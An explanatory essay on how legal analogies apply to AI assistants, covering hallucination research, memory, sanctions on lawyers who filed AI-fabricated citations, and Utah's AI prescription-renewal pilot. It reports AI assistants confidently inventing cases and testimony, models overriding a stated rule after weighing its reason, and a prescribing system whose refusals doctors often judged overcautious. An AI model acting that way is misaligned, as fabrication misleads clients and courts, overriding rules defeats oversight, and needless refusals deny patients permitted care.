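# Trainee, employee, agent, tool or product: where legal analogies for AI assistants fail

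## What a legal analogy assumes and how AI assistants go wrong

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or carries out tasks for a user. It runs on a large language model, which is software that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Three parties are usually involved: the developer, which builds the model; the deployer, the organisation that puts the assistant into use; and the user, who gives it instructions. Some assistants also take actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, and engineers call these assistants AI agents. When an assistant gives false advice or does something nobody wanted, a court or regulator may have to decide which of these parties is responsible for the damage.

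Legislatures wrote few of the existing rules with such programs in mind, so courts and regulators mostly reason by analogy. They liken the assistant to something that already has a place in the law. Five comparisons keep coming up: the trainee, the employee, the legal agent, the tool and the product. (A legal agent is a person who acts on another's behalf, under that other's control and with the consent of both. The person for whom the legal agent acts is the principal. The engineers' term "AI agent" has no legal meaning, and the shared word invites confusion.)

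A court reasoning by analogy finds a resemblance between a new thing and a known one, then applies the known thing's rule to the new one. The second step tends to cause trouble, because the rule rests on assumptions about the thing it first governed. In *Lewis v. Amorous*, a Georgia case of 1907, the court considered an argument that motor cars belonged in the same class as ferocious animals, with the same duties for their owners. It rejected the argument on the ground that a car is usually harmless until somebody drives it. Cars and bulls are both heavy, fast and dangerous to anyone in their way, but the rule for bulls depends on the fact that a bull acts on its own. General likeness is therefore weak support for applying an old rule to a new thing, unless the new thing has the particular feature on which the rule depends.

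### Saying what the AI is, and saying who answers for it

Courts and commentators use these comparisons to make two different claims. The first is that an assistant is an employee or a product, with all the legal consequences of that status. The second concerns only how far a human is responsible for the assistant. The English High Court made the second kind of claim in *Ayinde v Haringey* when it compared a lawyer's responsibility for AI research with responsibility for a trainee's work.

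The claim about the human can hold even if software and trainees differ in many ways. A lawyer must file only genuine citations, whoever or whatever drafted the document, so the comparison fails only if the kind of checking that suits a trainee does not suit the software. The claim about status is much harder to support because the software must match the legal category in nearly every respect. For instance, a legal agent must be a person, and a program does not become one by being useful.

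California has settled part of the question of who is responsible for harm caused by AI without using an analogy. Its statute AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to a 2026 article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit on responsibility for AI agents. The statute leaves open whether the system is a tool or a product, and which of the people behind it should pay.

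### What each status takes for granted

A trainee is a beginner supervised by a qualified person. The arrangement assumes that the trainee learns, so a supervisor who checks every line in the first month can move to spot checks by the twelfth. It also assumes that the trainee is careful because they hope to qualify. The supervisor is responsible for work that goes out under the supervisor's name, and a trainee who lies can lose their career.

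An employer tells an employee what to do and how to do it, and can discipline or dismiss an employee who does it badly. In exchange, the employer is vicariously liable, which means it pays for wrongs the employee commits in the course of the job even if it did nothing wrong itself. But the employee must first have committed a wrong, usually by being careless or dishonest, and that assumes an employee capable of taking care.

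Frankfurt Kurnit describes the American law of agency using the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the case law. The principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. The agent's acts then bind the principal if the principal authorised them, or if its conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that it had. An agent who oversteps may have to compensate the principal, so this legal model also assumes that the agent can owe duties and has money to pay compensation.

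A tool has no duties, and its user controls it, so the user is responsible for mistakes, or the maker is if the tool was faulty. Holding the user responsible is fair only if the user can foresee how the tool will fail. Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that a user's responsibility should grow with their capacity to make an informed choice, and gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI system while fully aware of its error rate.

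Product liability holds the maker responsible because it settled the design before the sale and can spread the cost of accidents through the price. In American law, a maker is strictly liable for manufacturing defects, which are errors in making the item, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. For design defects, the claimant generally has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. Makers must also warn of risks. As Herbosch points out, most bad AI outputs come from training and so count as design defects, which are harder to prove. The penalty falls on a company, and the law doesn't rely on the product learning from a reprimand.

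Herbosch thinks that today's AI agents resemble ordinary products more than people suppose, and that existing law needs adjusting more than replacing. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how the programs work and how they fail.

### How an assistant works

The developer trains the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions of text. The developer then trains it further, on example answers and ratings of answers, to respond helpfully to questions. After that, the developer usually freezes the weights and releases the model. Every user of a given version gets the same weights.

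When somebody types a question, the surrounding software assembles a single text from the developer's and deployer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and any notes saved from earlier sessions. The model computes a likely next token (a word or piece of a word), the software adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The whole text has to fit into the context window, the model's working space. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), a report from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts the context window of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

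Tools work through the same text. The model writes a request, such as to search the web or run a program. Software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Memory features also use this text, with software outside the model saving notes and putting some of them into a later context window. So the information an assistant can use is either in its weights, which do not change from one conversation to the next, or in its current context window.

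### Confident fabrication

The first of three traits that strain the legal comparisons is confident fabrication, more often called hallucination. AI assistants can make false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

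A language model can write fluently and still state falsehoods because spelling and sentence structure follow patterns that recur millions of times in the training text, while a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of producing valid statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that produces statements can also be used to judge them, by counting a statement as valid if the model assigns it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate in judging, minus some correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. Where facts are arbitrary, the model can judge validity little better than chance, so it must produce some falsehoods. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect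 the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, even if the training text contains no errors.

Later training teaches the model to admit ignorance to some extent, but the incentives often favour guessing. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Human raters also often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, and developers train models on those preferences.

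None of this makes a particular rate of fabrication inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, but also evidence that models have usable internal signals of their uncertainty. Developers can do better or worse at making a model act on those signals, and current measurements suggest that developers differ enormously.

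The most useful of these measurements comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics, with law and health among the subject areas. The model gets no search tool or documents. It is told that it should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, which are the wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis) keeps that formula but drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of 2025.

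| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% | November 2026 |

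The November figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to get right, and held back or was partly right on the others. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers were false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, which is fewer than five false answers per hundred questions. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 work out at roughly 65 right and 17 wrong per hundred, so it answered more questions correctly than Gemini but also gave nearly four times as many false answers.

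These are hard questions, answered without a search tool, so the figures don't show how often an assistant would err in an office. They do bear on the comparison with people, because we expect a junior who learns more to get better at noticing what they don't know. The figure for OpenAI's Astra rose from 50% to 59% between versions, while its overall score on the firm's index of capability rose by five points. Jackson and colleagues had already found in 2025 that general capability was a poor guide to this kind of reliability. A supervisor may therefore be wrong to check a new version's work less closely because it is more capable.

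### Lack of memory

The second trait is lack of memory. The model carries a correction from one task to the next only if something outside it stores the correction and supplies it again. Within a session, a correction stays in the context window and often works, but it does not change the model's weights.

The memory features of 2026 are an improvement on starting from nothing. Some preserve facts about the user, and others help with long jobs that overflow the context window. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it explained that its coding assistant used to summarise its work whenever the window filled up, and that each summary could lose details such as why an earlier fix had failed. Astra can keep running notes across windows and search the earlier material. This addresses forgetting in the middle of a job, but not whether an assistant applies last week's correction to a different job this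 week.

*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) tested how well AI assistants carry corrections from one task to another. In each of 71 scenarios, a person corrects an assistant while it works on one company, and the assistant later gets a task about another company, where the lesson may or may not apply. The corrections are ordinary office instructions, such as writing "USD" next to amounts or checking one source before another. With no memory, the assistant's average compliance score was 10%. Two products designed to remember facts raised it to 12% and 15%. Two methods that store procedures reached 34% and 49%, and a simple searchable archive of old sessions reached 55%. The paper's own system scored 95%. It uses a second model to rewrite each correction as a flat command, then inserts the command when it applies.

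The gap between 15% and 95% deserves some caution, because the same team built the test and the winning system, and the fact-storing products might do better with other settings. Still, the lower figures show that saving a correction helps little if nothing brings it back in the right form at the right time. The trainee comparison fits especially badly when it comes to explaining rules. A good supervisor explains the reason for a rule, but when Vahdat and Vaezipoor attached a one-sentence reason to each rule, compliance stayed flat or fell slightly. They report that the model sometimes weighed the reason and overrode the rule.

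Stored memory can also preserve mistakes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied AI agents that write down lessons from their own work. A faulty lesson shapes the agent's next attempt, and the agent may learn it again from the stored record of that attempt, even if somebody has deleted the original. In a simulated household, one smaller model completed 29% of tasks with no memory and 7% with a well-known method for storing lessons. With the same method, two other models improved from about 70% to around 90% or better. Memory often helps, but somebody has to check whether it helps the agent in use.

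Corrections could in principle go into the weights themselves, and researchers are working on this. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) presents a method that turns feedback on a mistake into a small add-on to the model's weights. Over three encounters with a task, the method's recovery rate was nearly double that of an agent that simply tried again. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) discusses a November paper in which a model repairs a deliberately damaged version of itself, and thinks the paper may come to look like a turning point. If such methods reach ordinary products, this trait will weaken. They would also complicate product law, since the product that caused the harm might no longer be exactly the one the developer sold.

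### Nothing to lose

The third trait is that sanctions cannot reach the model. A sanction is a penalty meant to deter, such as a fine, dismissal, loss of a licence or prison, and the model has no assets, licence or career. Frankfurt Kurnit observes that AI agents cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. When a deployer stops using an assistant, the same model weights continue to serve everyone else, so this only resembles dismissal.

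Training already resembles punishment in that the developer's software scores the model's outputs and shifts the weights away from those that score badly, which changes the model's behaviour. But the developer decides whether to retrain the model and carries out the retraining. The client who received the false advice cannot do it, and a court could only order the company to do it. Liability also deters through companies' decisions. On Herbosch's economic account, a company deciding whether to spend more on safety compares the cost of the precaution with the cost of the claims it expects to face. The developer and the deployer can make that comparison because they will pay those costs.

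Users sometimes put pressure on the assistant in the prompt, but there is little evidence that this makes answers more accurate. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a sentence expressing one of six emotions, including fear and anger, before otherwise identical questions. They ran three models on six standard tests, from school mathematics to medical examinations. Accuracy usually moved very little in either direction, and on the medical questions "I am extremely afraid" had only a modestly larger effect than "I am afraid". The effects varied more on questions about social situations. The study tested emotional wording, which is milder than a threat.

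*Under Pressure* (2026) does include a threat, and the wording affected the results. A very small model, with 0.8 billion weights, attempted four tasks five times under each of several framings. It passed every hidden check in 9 of 20 runs under threat, against 1 of 20 under a calm framing, but explicitly honest language appeared in only 2 of the threatened runs, against 7 of the calm ones. Twenty runs of such a small model are weak evidence. A framing about approval also produced 9 full passes on the hidden checks, so fear of a penalty is a poor explanation for either result. Both framings are extra words in the context window, and they disappear when the session ends.

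## The trainee lawyer comparison in Ayinde v Haringey

In *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided on June 6, 2025, two judges of the English High Court compared a lawyer's duty to check AI research with the duty to check a trainee's work. They were ruling on two cases in which lawyers had relied on court decisions that do not exist. The judges were using the High Court's power to enforce lawyers' duties to the courts, so they had to decide what to do about the lawyers, while the underlying disputes were a matter for other judges.

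### The two cases

Frederick Ayinde had asked the London Borough of Haringey for housing. The council decided that he had no priority need and did not house him while it reviewed that decision, so he went to court with the help of a charity, Haringey Law Centre. His barrister, Sarah Forey, wrote the grounds of the claim and cited five decisions that do not exist. One carried the reference number of a real case about business rates. Forey also wrote that the Housing Act requires a council to provide temporary housing, when the Act only permits it.

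The council's solicitor could not find the five cases and wrote to the law centre in February 2025. A paralegal there asked Forey for copies that day and the next, asked twice more that month, and never received any. In March Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the mistakes as cosmetic. She told the paralegal that she was still learning and asked whether somebody could check the draft. The supervising solicitor answered that it could be sent with "me" changed to "we".

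A judge later ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Forey had told him that she dragged one of the citations from her own list of cases, and he did not believe her. She denied using AI, though she later said she might have relied on AI-written summaries in search results without realising what they were. No court established that AI was involved. The High Court of Justice saw two possibilities, that Forey had deliberately put in fake cases or that she had used AI and lied about it, and either would be contempt of court. The judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and because questions remained about who had trained and supervised her, but they referred her to her regulator.

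In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, put 45 citations before the court. Eighteen were to cases that did not exist, and many of the real cases did not contain the quoted words or were irrelevant to the point. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, using public AI tools, search engines and websites, and Hussain had relied on it without checking. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The court accepted that Hussain had not known the citations were false, since a deliberate fraud like this was bound to fail, but it referred him to his regulator too.

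### What the court compared

The court calls AI a tool in paragraph 5 and makes the trainee comparison in two sentences of paragraph 8. It says that a lawyer who uses AI for research, or relies on someone else who did, must check the results against authoritative sources such as the National Archives' database of judgments. It says this responsibility is no different from that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee solicitor or a pupil barrister (a barrister still in supervised training), "or on information obtained from an internet search".

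As descriptions of AI, the comparisons to a trainee and to an internet search contradict each other, because only the trainee is a person. They agree only that the lawyer has to check the work, which was the point the court needed. In a footnote, the judges described the technology itself in terms of word prediction and training data, which would not describe a trainee.

The comparison is hard to fault as an account of the lawyer's responsibility. It explains why Hussain was answerable for research that his own client had done. But it also suggests to busy lawyers that they can check AI output the way they already check a junior's work. They developed those habits by working with people, and some of them are unsafe with software.

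### How a pupil earns trust

In paragraph 21, the High Court described the official arrangements for pupils. Supervisors must have suitable training. They must give the pupil a training programme that leads to a published list of competences, document progress against that list, and carry out appraisals. Nobody may sign the pupil off until the pupil meets the standards. These arrangements assume that the pupil is the same person from one appraisal to the next, and that most corrections a supervisor makes in October will still hold in March.

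A law firm could try to do the same with an AI assistant, and Utah is attempting something similar in medicine with its staged review of an AI prescriber. But the sign-off would apply to one version of one model, and the developer may replace that version within weeks. Appraisal also wouldn't have its usual effect, because an assistant may not carry a correction over to its next task.

Forey was a pupil when she wrote the grounds. She said she had received little formal supervision in her first six months and none in the next six, when nobody checked her written work. Her chambers disputed this, and the court left the matter to the regulator. One of the two cases behind the comparison may therefore be an example of trainee supervision failing, so it would be wrong to compare unreliable software with trainees on the assumption that supervisors are careful and juniors are honest.

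Even so, an AI assistant differs greatly from a trainee. Juniors make plenty of mistakes, but they seldom invent a case, and the profession has relied on that. The law centre did not routinely check the citations that barristers sent it, and its staff told the court it had not occurred to them that a barrister would rely on cases that do not exist. This habit was risky but rarely did harm when people did all the drafting, and it lets invented cases through when an AI assistant has contributed.

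A person's behaviour can also show that their research is unreliable. Forey said she was still learning, which should have worried the solicitor, and when the paralegal asked for copies of the cases, none arrived. Asking for copies is a good test of a human researcher, who cannot easily produce a judgment that was never written. The test failed in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first made the problem of AI-invented citations famous. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited, one of them went back to ChatGPT, which generated text that they filed as excerpts. An assistant that can search a real database may do better today, but the lawyer still has to check its answers against the database.

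One English tribunal had suggested telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court of Justice doubted that this would reduce the risk much. Recent measurements support that doubt more for some models than for others. The AA-Omniscience test gives every model such an instruction, and some leading models still guess far more often than others. A lawyer cannot tell from a confident paragraph whether the model that wrote it is one that often guesses.

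### The American rule on non-lawyer assistants

The American Bar Association had made a slightly different comparison a year earlier. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises lawyers on generative AI under the association's model rules of conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. On supervision, it relies on Rule 5.1, which makes managing lawyers responsible for reasonable safeguards across the firm, and Rule 5.3, which covers help from people who are not lawyers. Under the opinion, managers should set a clear policy on AI and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to see that people follow it.

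Rule 5.3 suits AI better than the trainee comparison does because it assumes less about the helper. Under the official comment, supervisors should take into account that non-lawyers lack legal training and are not subject to professional discipline. The comment also applies the rule to outside services, such as online storage of client files. A lawyer who starts from this rule will not expect the helper to be protecting a future career. However, a paralegal can lose a job and remember last week's instructions, so the rule's usual methods, instruction and oversight of conduct, only partly carry over to AI.

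The opinion is also more specific than the English judgment about how much to check. The amount needed depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested an AI tool on a small batch of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to review every contract by hand when using it to summarize a larger set. That approach is sensible for contract summaries, where an occasional error may be tolerable, but not for citations in a court filing, as simple arithmetic shows.

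### Forty citations

Suppose that a brief contains 40 citations and that each has a 1% chance of being invented, independently of the rest. The chance that all 40 are real is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about one in three such briefs would contain at least one invented case.

Suppose exactly one of the brief's 40 citations is invented and the supervising lawyer checks ten at random. The lawyer has a 25% chance of catching it, and would have to check 36 to have a 90% chance. Without that assumption, finding no invented citations among the ten lowers the chance that the brief contains one only from 33% to 26%.

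Spot checks work much better against carelessness that produces many fake citations. In Al-Haroun's case, 18 of the 45 citations were to non-existent cases, so a random check of three would have found at least one about 79% of the time, and a check of ten almost always. As tools improve and fake citations become rarer, a spot check becomes less likely to find the ones that remain, though a single one is still enough to get a lawyer into trouble.

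(Real inventions probably cluster, because models know less about obscure points. For a given average rate, clustering means that fewer briefs contain an invention but that the bad ones contain several. It also gives the supervisor a reason to look hardest at the unfamiliar cases.)

Spot checks seem to work on trainees partly because ten careful citations are evidence of a person's habits, which extend to the other thirty. A trainee who does not know which ten the supervisor will pick also has a reason to be careful with all of them. The prospect of a check does not make a model more accurate. A firm can still measure how often a model invents citations, but that takes far more than ten. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the firm would need to check about 300 citations without finding a fake. It would then have to start again with the next version, since a newer model can be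 worse in this respect, as OpenAI's Astra was.

Looking up 40 references to check that the cases exist is tedious but quick, and software can do most of it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a database of court decisions about AI fabrications, writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he has built an automated reference checker. So there is hardly any reason to check only a sample of references when the question is whether the cases exist.

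### Error rates of legal research tools

Checking that a cited case exists is easier than checking that it supports the argument. In its order in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, distinguished fabrications, where the case or quotation does not exist, from inaccuracies, where the case is real but does not support what the brief says. The judges thought inaccuracies might be more dangerous in the long run, because nobody can spot them without reading the case.

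Legal publishers try to prevent fabrication by having the model search a library of real cases and write its answer from what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This helps but does not solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the hallucination rate of such tools at 17% to 33%, citing tests that Magesh and colleagues at Stanford ran in 2024. Their study counts inaccuracies as well as fabrications. Some vendors appear to use a narrower definition, under which a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would count as free of hallucinations. The Ninth Circuit adopted the study's broader definition and called the narrower one irrational.

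These rates are per answer, not per citation. If a lawyer asks ten research questions and each answer has a 17% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that at least one does is about 84%. At 33%, it is about 98%. The rates are now two years old, and models have changed a lot since. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit described them as the most recent independent data it knew of and accepted that they might have fallen. They are best treated as historical data and as a reason to ask vendors for current results that count both kinds of error.

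The trainee comparison fits inaccuracies better than it fits fabrications. According to the Ninth Circuit, the common faults of the newer tools are misunderstanding what a case decided, presenting an argument the court rejected as if it were the ruling, and confusing which courts' decisions bind which other courts. The judges compared these with the mistakes of a first-semester law student. A supervisor who reads each cited case, as a good supervisor of students would, catches these mistakes and also any invented cases, since those cannot be found.

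### The people who signed

There is a good defence of the comparison even if software is nothing like a junior lawyer. The court made lawyers answer for AI research, and lawyers, unlike AI assistants, have a licence, an income and a reputation to lose. The High Court listed possible sanctions, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases of deliberate deception, a criminal charge with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It added that criticism alone would rarely be enough.

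American courts place the same duty on the lawyer who signs a filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer certifies by signing that the filing's legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and appeals courts have similar rules. Three sets of sanctions in 2026 show how this works when several people stand between the AI and the lawyer who signs.

In *LNU v. Blanche*, two California immigration lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, left the legal arguments in their briefs to law graduates who were not yet licensed. They said the firm had banned AI and had told the graduates to check their citations, but admitted that they did not normally check the citations themselves. The opening brief cited two cases that do not exist, and the government's lawyers did not point this out. Sethi then asked to correct the "typographical errors" by substituting real cases that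 had similar names but did not support his arguments. Rounds told the judges three times that AI had not been used, then conceded that it was possible. Both lawyers later accepted that it was probable.

The Ninth Circuit fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. The court made clear that using AI broke no rule. The breach lay in signing and filing, and would have been the same if a person had made up the cases. The case is a warning to anyone who uses the trainee comparison as a guide to checking, because the firm gave its real trainees the usual trust and the fabrications probably came in through them.

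Five days later, Judge Sharion Aycock of the federal court for the Northern District of Mississippi removed all four lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a dispute over legal fees in which both sides had cited invented cases. The two from out of state, Kathleen Wilson and Kathryn Williams, had used AI without checking the results. They were fined $2,500 and $3,500 and may not appear in that court for two years. Their local colleagues, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, had not used AI and had not known that anyone else had. But their signatures were on filings they had not reviewed, and each had to pay $1,000. A Delaware magistrate judge was less strict with a local lawyer, finding three lawyers in breach but fining only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local lawyer, who was not fined, had received the filing at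 the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

The closest match to the trainee comparison is the penalty for Lenden Webb, the managing partner of a small California firm. A junior lawyer there, Katherine Cervantes, filed a brief with a citation that joined a real case name to a real case number from another state. She said she was using AI research on the legal database Westlaw for the first time and something had gone wrong while she copied and pasted. According to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff* (2026), Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, denied that its tools had produced the citation. The judge had already penalised Cervantes in the Northern District of California's *Hill v. Workday* (2025), where he found that the failure to read the law was obvious, although the source of the citation was unclear.

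In the Northern District of California's *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the same judge fined Webb $1,001 and ordered training on supervision and AI. Webb had not helped to draft the brief, but his name was on it. The judge wrote that a supervising lawyer should at a minimum read every pleading and check the citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) calls the case rare because the penalty was mainly for failing to oversee someone else.

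Sethi, Rounds, Ridgeway and McClinton said they had not known AI was involved. A duty to take special care with AI output would not have helped them, because they did not think they were reading any. The signature rule avoids this problem because it requires the same reading whoever or whatever wrote the draft. On this point, the American courts give clearer instructions than the trainee comparison does.

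### The continuing run of cases

The number of cases has not yet fallen, as it eventually should if punishing lawyers works well. The programmer Willison (2025) recalls assuming in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, Charlotin's database listed 116 cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that it had 712 by the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The database's page showed 1,455 on May 17, 2026. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reports a total of 2,184 on October 10, including 1,492 in the United States.

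These totals work out at just under three new cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in 2026, with no clear change between spring and autumn of 2026. Lawyers and litigants probably use AI more every month, so a steady rate might mean that the average user has become more careful. It might also mean that Charlotin can't add cases any faster.

The database has other limits as a test of deterrence. It omits fakes that nobody noticed, because Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. More importantly, many of the people in it are not lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted by Willison, analysed the database for Stanford in October 2025 and found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. They often turn to AI because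 they cannot afford a lawyer, and the threat of professional discipline cannot deter them since they have no licence to lose.

Sanctions also arrive late. The Mississippi filings date from November 2025 and the penalties from June 2026, so the tougher orders of that summer could hardly have shown up in the October count. Those orders were a response to earlier failure. In July 2025 a judge in Alabama removed three Butler Snow lawyers from a case. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she wrote that invented authority called for much more than "reprimands and modest fines". The law firm Steptoe agrees that modest fines did not slow the spread.

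Penalties have since grown, and courts continue to see new cases. A New York federal judge ordered one lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that in September 2026 the state's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal for a client convicted of murder included police testimony made up by ChatGPT. A citation checker would not have caught the made-up testimony.

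Individual lawyers provide more direct evidence than the totals, and some of it is discouraging. Wilson apologised to the Mississippi court in person on January 20, 2026. On March 16 and 18, while awaiting her penalty, she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that contained more AI fabrications. Williams was a partner in a firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify the output of its research software, and most of the professional courses she took in 2025 had covered AI. The Northern District of Mississippi found that she had ignored the policy. These two cases show that deterrence can fail with people who know the risk and have a great deal to lose. They don't show how often it works, because lawyers who started checking after reading about such cases do not appear in the court records.

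Lawyers may skip the check partly because doing so usually has no consequences. If an AI assistant invents 1% of its citations, about two in three briefs with 40 citations will contain no invented citations, and the other side may not notice the problem in the third. Each uneventful filing makes the next check seem less necessary. Skipping the check also saves hours immediately, while any penalty, though severe, comes much later.

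Fear of punishment can also make things worse after the mistake. Forey would not give a straight account of her sources, and Sethi and Rounds passed off fabrications as typing errors. Courts have responded by treating honesty as a reason for leniency. When the High Court of Justice decides how to respond, it considers whether the lawyer gave an immediate and truthful explanation. The Ninth Circuit said that Sethi and Rounds might have received lesser sanctions if they had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief. It attributed the severity of the discipline, including the suspension, to their repeated lack of candour.

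## An AI prescriber on probation in Utah

In *Ayinde*, the trainee comparison described a lawyer's duty to check. Utah has treated the software itself as a trainee. Under an agreement the state announced on January 6, 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions, and doctors check all of its early decisions but only a sample of the later ones.

### What the agreement allows

A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test an AI product. Doctronic's permission comes from the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the office can extend it once by up to 12 more.

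A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the details with records from Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy; otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The agreed list has 192 entries, from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

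Prescribing without a licence is normally unlawful. Utah's licensing division has agreed not to enforce that rule against these renewals, and it has relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. It has also agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is being named as the prescriber. Unlike a trainee's supervisor, who ordinarily has a licence at stake, that doctor does not risk theirs over the renewal. Patients keep their right to sue.

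Under the signed agreement, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before anything reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Press accounts describe a stricter first phase. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) attributes a similar rule to Doctronic. The agreement contains no such rule, and because its drug list has nine categories, the press version would mean 2,250 advance reviews before full automation. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so Doctronic may have chosen to do more than the agreement requires.

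The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark.

Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the system approved and refused, how many of those a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also report complaints and any patient harm it becomes aware of. The agreement has no insurance clause, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to supply an insurance policy. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* page mentions malpractice insurance without naming the insurer.

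### Results and objections

The first five months of results came from Doctronic's own doctors. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer asked for more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. The system declined to renew in the other 28%, and doctors considered 31% of those refusals too cautious.

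The 97% figure is generous because one doctor's approval is enough. A bigger problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so both will miss failing kidneys if the patient doesn't know about them. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* made a related point, that the rules for referring cases to a doctor cannot respond to data the system never sees (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The American College of Physicians also objects that agreement rates alone do not establish safety.

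The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. In an April 20 letter, it asked for immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about dose, side effects and interactions. The state refused the next day, mainly because doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

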